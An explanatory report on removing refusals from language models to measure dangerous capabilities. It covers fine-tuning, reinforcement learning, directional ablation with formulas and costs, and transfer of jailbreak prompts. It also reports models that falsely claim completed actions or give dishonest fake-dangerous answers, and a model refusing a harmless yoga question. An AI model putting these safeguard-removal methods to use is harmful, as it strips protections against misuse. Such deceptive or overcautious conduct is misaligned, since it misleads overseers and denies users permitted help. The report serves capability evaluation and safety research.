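# Removing refusals from language models to measure their dangerous capabilities

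## Dangerous-capability tests and the problem of refusals

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give serious help with severe harm, such as a biological attack or a break-in at a power company. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and their developers train them to refuse requests for such help. This training interferes with the test, because if a model refuses to answer a question about growing a dangerous virus, the tester records a failure, just as they would for a model with no knowledge of virology.

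Evaluators therefore try to stop the model from refusing before they test it. Some change the model, usually by training it further. Others look for prompts (the text a user types in) that get past the refusals. The practice raises three questions: how the methods work and how they compare on the same models, how much they raise the model's test scores, and whether the resulting score gives any upper bound on what someone intent on misuse could get from the model.

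### What the tests decide

Developers run these tests mainly to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It counts as Critical if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

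OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026. Astra was the first of the company's models to reach that level, and OpenAI said it therefore requires stronger safeguards. The definitions above come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, and the thresholds may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

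Organisations outside the AI companies also test models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to assess Astra's cyber capabilities before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The non-profit SecureBio builds biology tests that OpenAI and Meta use, and university groups study the models that anyone can download.

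Developers need to measure what a model can do without refusals because refusals are themselves a safeguard, and a developer cannot decide how strong a safeguard must be without knowing what the model could do if it failed. OpenAI lists refusals alongside two other protections against malicious users: monitoring how people use the model and limiting access to people it trusts. If the company tested the refusing model, found it harmless and relaxed the monitoring, that finding would depend entirely on the refusals, and anyone who got around them would face no other safeguard. OpenAI therefore says it tests a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may have to be a separate variant of the model. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people keep finding ways to get better performance from a finished model.

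Scores from the refusing model are still useful. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), a comparison of methods for testing how persuasive models are, notes that the field has no common protocol for refusals. Counting each refusal as zero shows how the product performs for users, while leaving refusals out shows how the model performs when it cooperates. Both are legitimate, but it is a mistake to read the first kind of score as the second.

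There is some evidence that a model's refusals are a poor guide to what it would produce without them. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on their hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, their resistance to a persistent questioner, and the usability of their output once they complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the models that resisted best did not produce less usable content when they gave way. The correlations between the three measures ranged from about 0.33 to 0.56. Twelve models is a small sample for a correlation, and the automated judge gave scores roughly 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models, but a ranking is enough to support the conclusion about refusals.

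### Inside the model and outside it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Code World Model, an open model from Meta, has 32 billion weights and is small by current standards. When a user sends text, the software breaks it into short pieces called tokens, turns these into numbers, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The intermediate results, called activations, exist only while the model processes that text, and different text produces different activations.

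A developer first trains a model's weights on an enormous body of text, from which the model picks up most of its knowledge, and then fine-tunes it by training the same weights further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning that rewards the model for declining certain requests and answering the rest. The model can keep its knowledge of the subjects it is trained to refuse. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) cites earlier findings that safety training may act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, and that later fine-tuning can erode it even when the new examples are harmless. Unlearning is a more ambitious kind of training that aims to remove the knowledge itself.

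Commercial services usually add filters, which are separate programs that screen what the user sends or what the model writes back. Isaac and Gervais note that a filter can block or rewrite an answer without changing the model's computation. Users can find it hard to tell this filtering from a refusal by the model. Jin and colleagues separated the two where they could, and found that silent blocking by the service, with no refusal from the model, reached 78.6% for the most heavily filtered system they tested. Retraining the model's weights doesn't affect a filter, but someone who runs the model on their own machines can avoid the service's filter. A "refusal rate" reported for a commercial service therefore combines filtering and model refusals unless the evaluator separates them. From here on, "refusal" means a refusal by the model itself.

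### The word "gradient"

Much of the literature describes attacks on refusals as "gradient-based", a term that covers two quite different activities. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable quantity. Each number gives the direction and rate at which some measure of error would change if that quantity increased slightly. The two activities differ in which quantities the gradient covers.

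In training, the list covers the weights. The software computes the error on a batch of examples, works out the gradient, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Fine-tuning a model on examples in which it complies makes it refuse less. This changes the model itself, so it affects the model's behavior on every prompt.

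The other activity leaves the weights unchanged and computes the gradient with respect to the input. Here the "error" is the model's failure to comply, and the software uses the gradient to find token swaps in the prompt that might reduce it. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so the gradient only approximates a swap's effect, and the software has to test the candidates. The result is a string of text, often gibberish to a human reader. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Many other prompt attacks use no gradients. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran five prompt attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Two use gradients, one uses the model's own estimates of how probable a text is, one automatically refines a prompt over repeated attempts, and one is a prompt written by a person.

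Directional ablation can also suppress refusals, and it requires no gradient training. A researcher records a model's activations on requests it refuses and on comparable requests it answers, subtracts one average from the other, and treats the difference as the direction that represents refusal. Projecting that direction out of the activations, or editing the weights so that their outputs have no component along it, suppresses refusals in many open models. Practitioners call this abliteration, though Isaac and Gervais complain that people use the word loosely for temporary edits to activations, permanent edits to weights, and the "uncensored" models that hobbyists publish afterwards.

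The rest of this report focuses on gradient training of the weights. It compares this with prompt search and directional ablation, because an evaluator can choose any of the three.

### What an attacker can reach

The choice of method also depends on which kind of user the evaluator has in mind, because a person with the model's files can do things that a paying customer cannot.

| Access | Prompts, by hand or by trial and error | Gradient-guided prompt search | Fine-tuning | Direct edits to activations or weights |
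|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, on any data | Yes |
| Fine-tuning service | Yes | Only by way of another model | Yes, on the provider's terms | No |
| Prompts only | Yes | Only by way of another model | No | No |

A model has open weights when its developer has published the files. Che and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets the files through theft or a leak is in the same position as someone who downloads them. With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the company trains a private copy on its own computers, so the company can inspect the examples, reject the job, or keep its filters running on the result. These checks offer some protection, though how much depends on the provider. Che and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ten examples were enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI never released for download.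 A customer who can only send prompts has no access to the model's gradients, but can use an open model to find a prompt that gets past refusals and then try it on the closed one, where it sometimes works.

OpenAI says the effort put into a test should match the access attackers will have, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights will be released. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight release, but Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta acknowledges that a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning and says it plans to add this.

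The assumption looks weak, because once someone with the skill to remove a model's refusals has published the result, a malicious user with no expertise can download it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) lists several uncensored versions of open models that are already publicly available. A better defence of Meta's decision is that its model scored at or below other open models on most of the tests, so releasing it added little to what was already available. But Meta did not fine-tune the other models either, so the comparison is open to the same doubt.

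Che and colleagues argue that changing a model's weights is a useful test even when people can only prompt the model. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts (there are more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe), so the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the worst possible. Che and colleagues propose attacking the weights as a stress test, much as engineers load a building well beyond its intended use. They tested whether success at attacking the weights predicts success at attacking through prompts.

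### Three kinds of test

Refusals do not affect every test equally, and the format has a lot to do with it.

The standard multiple-choice test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) and which cost over $200,000 to build. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Specialists worked out how an attacker might proceed in biology, chemistry and computer security, then wrote questions on knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous knowledge. They removed sensitive and export-controlled material, which allowed them to publish the test. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 4,157 questions. Later work uses fewer. *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

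According to Li and colleagues, a low score on WMDP suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but a high score does not show that it is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. A low score is evidence of missing knowledge only if the model answers as well as it can, which models usually do on WMDP. Meta ran four open models on the biology questions, and they scored between 78% and 86%. The only one that refused any questions was gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, which refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions. Exam questions probably do not look much like requests for help with a weapon, which may explain why refusals were rare.

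Harder multiple-choice tests are meant to measure practical skill. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, and human experts average 22% on it. Meta's four models scored between 24% and 41% on the 101 questions that need no image, a slightly different set from the one the experts answered.

In a free-response test, the model writes out its answer and a grader, usually another language model, marks it. Refusals make a released model's scores least reliable on the tests whose questions most resemble the harm. Some tests look harmless, such as BioLP-Bench, which gives the model a laboratory protocol containing a mistake that would ruin the experiment and asks it to find the mistake. Others ask about the harm more directly. Gryphon Free Response, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has long-form questions on five stages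 of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release, with a detailed marking scheme for each. The expert baseline is about 20%, but the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every time. Wallace and colleagues report that this was the only one of their four main biology tests on which it refused substantially.

Agent tasks give the model tools, such as a command line, and let it work through many steps. In cybersecurity, the usual task is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string. A script can check the string, so grading doesn't require human judgment. Cybench collects 40 such challenges from past professional-level competitions. Cyber ranges are larger. They emulate a network in which the agent has to find one weakness, use it to reach another machine, and continue from there. They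 are closer to a real intrusion, though Wallace and colleagues say theirs are still less complex than a company's systems.

An agent can also decline without saying so. On Cybench, Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge but never ran the commands. Meta calls these "soft refusals" and suggests they may help explain why the model solved none of the hardest challenges. The other three models each solved one of the eight hardest, but a difference of one challenge is too small to support a firm conclusion. Wallace and colleagues report that the same model never refused on their own cyber tests. Both reports may be right, because a search for explicit refusals would miss a model that only gives advice.

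## How a refusal enters a test score

A test score depends both on how often a model attempts the questions and on how good its attempts are. Take a test of N questions, of which the model attempts A and gets K right. If a refusal earns nothing, the score S is

S = K/N = (A/N) × (K/A) = c·v

The compliance rate, c, is the share of questions the model attempts. Validity given compliance, v, is the share of those attempts that are correct or usable, or the average mark per attempt if graders give partial marks. A score of 20% could come from a model that answers every question and gets 20% right, or from one that refuses 80% of the questions and answers the rest correctly.

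### Splitting the change in score

An evaluator tests the model before and after removing its refusals. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the score changes by c1·v1 − c0·v0. Adding and subtracting c1·v0 gives

c1·v1 − c0·v0 = (c1 − c0)·v0 + c1·(v1 − v0)

The term (c1 − c0)·v0 is the ability that the intervention uncovered, assuming the model's new attempts are as accurate as its attempts were before. The term c1·(v1 − v0) is the ability that the intervention itself added or damaged.

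In an invented example, a model attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 right, so c0 = 0.4, v0 = 0.5 and the score is 0.20. After refusal removal, it attempts all 100 and gets 45 right, so c1 = 1, v1 = 0.45 and the score is 0.45. The uncovered ability is (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = +0.30 and the damage is 1 × (0.45 − 0.5) = −0.05, which add up to the rise of 0.25. By this calculation, the original model would have scored 0.50 if it had answered every question, so even the higher measured score is a little too low.

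The split is partly a convention. Adding and subtracting c0·v1 instead would give +0.27 and −0.02, because the damage on the 60 newly attempted questions would then be subtracted from the uncovered ability. The version above puts all the damage in one term, which suits an evaluator who wants to know what the original model could do.

The intervention can also add ability. Isaac and Gervais gave three small models from Alibaba's Qwen family 30 defensive security tasks each. The released models refused 17% of the tasks and scored 0.46 on average. After fine-tuning on similar tasks, they refused none and scored 0.87. Perfect answers to the refused tasks would have added at most 0.17, so at least 0.24 of the 0.41 gain came from better answers to tasks the models already attempted.

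### When the refused questions are different

The formula assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. That may be false, since the questions closest to real harm may also be the hardest. In the invented example, suppose that after refusal removal the model still gets 20 of its original 40 questions right, and gets 25 of the other 60. The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives damage of 0.05, but there is no evidence of damage. Accuracy fell from 50% to 45% only because the previously refused questions were harder.

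If accuracy falls on the 40 questions that the model attempted both times, the cause is either damage or chance, because the questions are the same. But this comparison doesn't show whether the intervention damaged performance on the other 60. The original model may have been able to answer 25 of those correctly, or it may have been able to answer 30 and lost five to the intervention.

Some evidence suggests that refused questions are no harder than others. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the WMDP questions, both in their original multiple-choice form and without options, so that the model had to write an answer. The questions were then grouped by how often each model refused the written form. Multiple-choice accuracy was roughly the same across the groups, and in some subjects the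 models did at least as well on the questions they refused most often.

So refusals seem to be a minor concern on WMDP, at least for models of this size. They could still matter on harder tests, which require more than knowing the facts. The analysis also found no statistically significant correlation between refusals and accuracy, but that doesn't show there is none.

If the model refuses everything, as gpt-oss did on the Gryphon questions, the split can't be calculated, because with no attempts v0 is zero divided by zero. The whole score after refusal removal then counts as the rise. The evaluator can't tell from this test whether the intervention damaged the model, and needs a proxy set of harmless questions that the model will answer both before and after the intervention. The evaluator can estimate the damage on the harmful questions from any fall in accuracy on the harmless ones.

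Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, would have liked a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of none and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. They use proxies instead, and measure c and v on different questions. Their test of compliance is a set of 1,111 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, written by a language model and published without answers. Their measure of validity is accuracy on WMDP. They multiply the two and call the result "effective dangerous capabilities".

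The product equals the share of harmful requests that a model would answer correctly, but only if the model is as accurate on those requests as on WMDP. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will be too high if models are less accurate on harmful requests than on WMDP. Guessing also raises v, so a model that complied with every request but knew none of the answers would still score 0.25.

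Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the biology requests, and the altered models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and barely changed when the researchers removed the refusals. Almost all of the measured gap therefore comes from the (c1 − c0)·v0 term. The gap widens with size largely because larger models answer more of the questions correctly.

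The same fine-tuning that left WMDP accuracy nearly unchanged typically lowered the models' scores by 10 to 30 percentage points on 100 trivia questions that they had to answer in their own words. An evaluator who used only WMDP, which is multiple-choice, would have estimated the damage at nearly zero.

### Why the format matters so much

How much refusals can lower a score depends on how the test collects answers. At one extreme, the testing software gets an answer without having the model write anything. It shows the model a question with four options, reads the probability the model gives to each option as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer.

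This is how researchers usually score WMDP. Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated highest as its answer. They ran the test with lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program that computes the log-probability of each option in a multiple-choice task (lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture*). Work on unlearning, such as *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), has kept the program's standard prompts and scoring.

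This method can't record a refusal. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to a word that opens a refusal, 6% to B, and less than 2% to each of the other letters. In a conversation it would almost certainly refuse, but the program records B, the most probable letter. Compliance is therefore always 1, both before and after refusal removal, so (c1 − c0)·v0 is zero and the score can change only if the model's ranking of the letters changes. Dombrowski and colleagues chose the method because they wanted to measure knowledge separately from willingness to share it. Epifantsev and colleagues found that deleting the refusal direction from Llama's activations left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, which suggests that refusal training had not been lowering the score.

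Refusals do not cause a low WMDP score when the test is scored by comparing the likelihoods of the answer options, and an evaluator who removes refusals to raise that score has misunderstood the test. But "accuracy on WMDP" is ambiguous, because the test can also be scored on text the model generates. A user of lm-evaluation-harness can switch a task from comparing options to generating text with one setting, and other programs generate text by default. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made version of the test, prompts the model to write its answer as a letter in a fixed format and then calculates simple accuracy. A model can refuse in this version, and a refusal is scored the same as a wrong letter.

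Models rarely refuse WMDP questions, even when they write the answer letter themselves, and this is only partly because exam questions look harmless. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in written form but got right as multiple choice. When they gave Llama the question and the four options without specifying the form of the answer, the probability that its reply would open with the word that begins most of its refusals was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter cut this to about 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple choice with one right answer left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. So the options themselves have little effect on refusals, and most of the reduction comes from the instruction to reply with a single letter.

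They also looked inside the models for a cause. When Llama had to give a letter, the probability of the correct one jumped within a few middle layers. When it was asked to write an answer that it would refuse to give, the refusal built up gradually over many layers. They then disabled the ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the letter answers. The probability that the response would open with a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling ten randomly chosen heads changed it little. The rise is small and Qwen showed nothing similar, so the evidence for this mechanism comes from one model, although the instruction had an effect in both.

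A model has the most room to refuse when a question has no answer options. On the written-answer version of WMDP, Llama refused in 3,713 of 36,680 replies (about 10%) and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (a little over 1%). These questions are mild compared with the openly harmful requests in the Safety Gap study, nearly all of which the released Llama models refused.

Free-response tests also make v harder to measure, because there is no letter to check against a key. In agent tasks, a success is unambiguous, but a failure might be a soft refusal, which makes c harder to measure.

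### Counting refusals

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for stock phrases. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) looked for wording such as "I cannot fulfill your request". The released model refused 744 of 783 harmful prompts, and their fine-tuned version refused five.

A phrase search misses any refusal in unexpected words. It can also flag a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the answer. Lermen and colleagues therefore had a person read all 886 of the fine-tuned model's replies, including 103 to prompts about copyright, and added the refusals that the search had missed. They did not do the same for the released model, but counting any refusals missed there would only have made the contrast larger. A few mislabelled replies would not explain a gap between 744 and five, though they might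 explain a fall from 17% to 11%.

Newer work mostly uses a second language model as a judge. The judge reads the request and the reply and follows written instructions on what counts as a refusal, which differ between papers. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it offers only safety warnings or legal alternatives, but not if it partly complies and includes harmful details. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it retreats to general background, such as the history of explosives. Both rules are sensible, but neither covers an on-topic answer that is too vague to use.

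If vague answers earn nothing, counting them as attempts rather than refusals does not change the total score, but it does change how the change in score is split between uncovered ability and damage. In the invented example, the model refused 60 questions and got 20 of the other 40 right. Suppose 10 of the 60 "refusals" were vague attempts. Counting them as attempts gives c0 = 0.5 and v0 = 0.4, and S is still 0.20. But the uncovered ability falls from 0.30 to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the damage of 0.05 becomes a gain of 0.05, so the evaluator would no longer conclude that the intervention harmed the model.

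A yes-or-no refusal rate can mislead evaluators who are comparing models. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research prompts, argues that this rate ranks them incorrectly, and adds a scale for degrees of compliance. Isaac and Gervais's protocol separates explicit refusals from hedged refusals and partial compliance, and records disagreement on ambiguous replies instead of forcing a single label.

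Automatic labelling can also mistake a lack of information for a refusal. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer from documents they retrieve. Human annotators checked 100 of the automatic refusal labels, and when they disagreed with a label, it was almost always because they saw no refusal. Typically, the model had apologised for not having access to the documents it needed. An evaluator who counts such replies as refusals will wrongly expect refusal removal to turn them into answers.

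A commercial service's filters can also block requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) records blocks by the provider separately from refusals by the model, and blocks outnumbered refusals in most of the set-ups it tested. A block comes before any refusal, so nobody can see whether the model would have refused, and c0 then mainly measures the filter.

### Fluent wrong answers

Counting attempts is only half the job, and judges have more trouble with the other half. Many studies use the StrongREJECT rubric from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal (1) or not (0), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

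score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

This has the same form as c·v, applied to one reply at a time. A refusal scores zero, and for any other reply the average of the two ratings stands in for validity. But an answer can be specific and convincing yet wrong, and the formula doesn't account for that. The rubric also includes an instruction to err on the side of higher scores. When 4 and 5 seem equally apt on both scales, the judge must give two fives, which raises the score from 0.75 to 1. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) still uses a judge prompt with that instruction. The instruction is a reasonable precaution for catching every dangerous reply, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how many replies would work.

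Refusal removal can make this worse, because a model that has stopped refusing may also stop admitting what it can't do. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained two small open models using reinforcement learning that rewarded replies a judge model rated as breaking safety policy. The trained models claimed to have completed actions they could not carry out, and made up information about things that do not exist. A test that only counts refusals would record each of these replies as a success for the intervention. Some models also respond to harmful requests with answers that look dangerous but are wrong, and *Strategic Dishonesty* found that judges accept them.

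Evaluators can best protect a score by checking answers against a key, a script or an expert's marking scheme instead of judging their style. It also helps to report refusals and task scores separately, as Isaac and Gervais do. If refusals fall but the task score doesn't rise, they accept only the claim that refusals fell. One of their comparisons shows why evaluators also need a control. Deleting the refusal direction from the activations of the three Qwen models cut refusals from 17% to 11%, or by about five replies in 90, and raised the score from 0.46 to 0.50. Deleting a random direction cut refusals by the same amount and raised the score to 0.47. With so few replies, a difference of 0.03 is weak evidence that deleting the refusal direction uncovered any hidden capability.

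## Removing refusals by changing the weights

An evaluator who changes a model's weights wants to raise the compliance rate without making the answers less valid. The three main methods are supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and directional ablation. All three have brought refusals close to zero on common tests, but they need different materials and damage the model in different ways.

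| Route | What the evaluator supplies | What the software optimises | What comes out | Main threat to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Harmful requests, each with a compliant answer | The probability of those answers | New weights, or a small add-on | Broad loss of ability |
| Reinforcement learning | Harmful requests and a judge | The judge's average score | New weights | Answers that satisfy the judge but are false |
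| Directional ablation | Harmful requests and harmless requests | Nothing, in the basic version | Edited weights | Refusals that survive, and uneven damage |

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator pairs each harmful request with an answer that complies, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The error that this training reduces is called the cross-entropy loss, which Kabir and Tiganj write as

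L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(y*ₜ | x, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ is the weights, x is a request and y* is the answer to imitate. The term π_θ(…) is the probability the model assigns to token t of that answer, given the request and the tokens before it. The sum runs over the tokens of one answer, and E is the average over all the pairs. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the error, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. A model that normally refuses assigns a very low probability to the opening words of a compliant answer, so those words account for much of the error when training starts.

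Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Where a layer would normally multiply its input x by a matrix of weights W, it now computes

h = Wx + BAx

A is a matrix with few rows, which reduces the input to a handful of numbers, and B is a matrix with few columns, which expands them back to full size. Suppose W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million weights. If A has 10 rows and B has 10 columns, together they hold 160,000 numbers, or 0.25% as many. B starts at zero, so the addition does nothing until training begins. Training produces a small file, called an adapter, that people can share and attach to the original model.

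In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which had been the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. Afterward, the model refused almost none of their own prompts and only 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set. The loss of refusals extended to requests about copyright, a subject missing from the training examples. With those requests included, the refusal rate was still only 1.9%, so the model seems to have learned to comply in general and not just on the subjects it trained on.

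Lermen and colleagues found no sign of damage to Llama 2-Chat. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. But both tests are multiple-choice, and such tests did not reveal the Safety Gap models' losses on written answers, so Llama 2-Chat may have a similar loss that they did not detect.

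Fine-tuning can damage a model's capabilities because it trains the model to copy everything about the example answers, including their style and mistakes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on compliant answers written by a different model. Llama's error on an unrelated set of ordinary instructions and answers then fell from 1.91 to 1.63. They suspect this happened because the answers in that set resembled the other model's writing, which Llama had learned to imitate. If an evaluator takes the training answers from a weaker model, the stronger model may learn to answer less well than it can.

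### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning removes the need for answers to copy. The evaluator supplies harmful requests, the model writes its own replies, and a judge gives each reply a score. Training then raises the expected score:

J(θ) = E_x E_{y ∼ π_θ(·|x)} [ R(x, y) ]

The inner average is over replies y that the model itself produces for request x, and R(x, y) is the judge's score. The formula has no y*, the target answer that a model learns to copy in supervised fine-tuning. Judging whether a reply complies is easier than writing a good answer. This matters in dangerous subjects, where few people can write expert answers and a collection of them would be hazardous.

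Kabir and Tiganj used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each request, the model writes a group of replies, and the software compares each reply's score r with the others in the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four replies to one request score 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so the first three replies each have an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth has an advantage of +1.73. Training makes the tokens of the fourth reply more likely and those of the others less likely, with a cap on how far any single update can go. If all four replies had scored 1, every deviation from the average would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that request.

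This method may disturb the rest of the model's behaviour less than training it to copy someone else's text would, because the model learns from text it already produces some of the time. Its weakness is the judge that scores the text. Researchers often call the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a name that suits mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Kabir and Tiganj use this name but acknowledge that their reward came from a language model, which can make systematic errors. The trained model learns any such errors. If the judge can't tell a correct procedure from a made-up one that is stated confidently, training won't favour the correct one.

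OpenAI also chose reinforcement learning to remove the refusals of gpt-oss.

### Directional ablation

Arditi and colleagues introduced directional ablation, which needs harmful and harmless instructions but no answers to either. The refusal direction is the difference in average activations at a chosen layer:

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

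Each layer and token position has one such difference, and Arditi and colleagues chose among them by testing each on separate instructions. Removing a good candidate had to stop refusals and have little effect on harmless requests, and adding it had to cause refusals. They then scaled r to length 1, and from here on r means the scaled version.

To remove this direction from an activation x, the software measures how far x extends along r, which is the number rᵀx, and subtracts that much of r:

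x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

In two dimensions, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then rᵀx = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation is at right angles to r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The subtraction removes only the part of x that lies along r.

The same effect can be made permanent by editing the weights. Each layer adds its output to a running total of activations, and a matrix W produces that output. The edit replaces W with

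W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Since r has length 1, rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = 0, so the edited matrix can never add anything along r. If every matrix that adds to the running total gets the same edit, no activation can extend along r at all. Arditi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to removing r from the activations while the model runs. The procedure consists of averages and a matrix multiplication, with no error to reduce and no gradient. They put the computing cost at less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

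Arditi and colleagues tested the idea on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

They also compared ablation with fine-tuning on Llama-3 8B. The share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase was 95% for the original model, 1% after ablation and 0% after fine-tuning. A separate classifier labeled 15% of the replies safe after ablation and 8% after fine-tuning. Some of those replies were not hidden refusals. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an ablated model agreed to help and then explained why the Earth is round.

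An ablated model's refusal rate could still depend on its system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. Llama 2-Chat comes with one that tells the model to be safe. On a set of 159 harmful requests, the ablated 7-billion-parameter version complied 79.9% of the time without this prompt and 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Alibaba's Qwen models complied at similar rates with and without their own system prompt, and giving two of them Llama's prompt made little difference. An evaluator who ablated Llama 2-Chat but kept its default prompt would therefore still have measured mostly refusals.

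### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues described their work as proof that a refusal direction exists, and acknowledged that their method for finding it was probably not the best. Researchers have since asked whether a single direction is enough.

Subtracting the average harmless activation from the activation for each harmful prompt gives one difference per prompt. The average of these differences, r, can hide a lot of variation. Removing r removes the differences completely if they all point the same way, but if they spread out, it leaves a remainder that may still cause a refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that teaching a model to begin its refusals in varied ways can increase the spread and weaken ablation. How well ablation works may therefore depend on how the developer trained the refusals.

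*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, each of which could control refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from 2026. The researchers took 11 sets of prompts that models should decline or not answer directly, for reasons ranging from hate speech to missing information, and computed a direction for each set. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet in all three models they tested,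 adding almost any of the directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, with some leading to moral objections and others to terse confusion or reminders that the model is not human.

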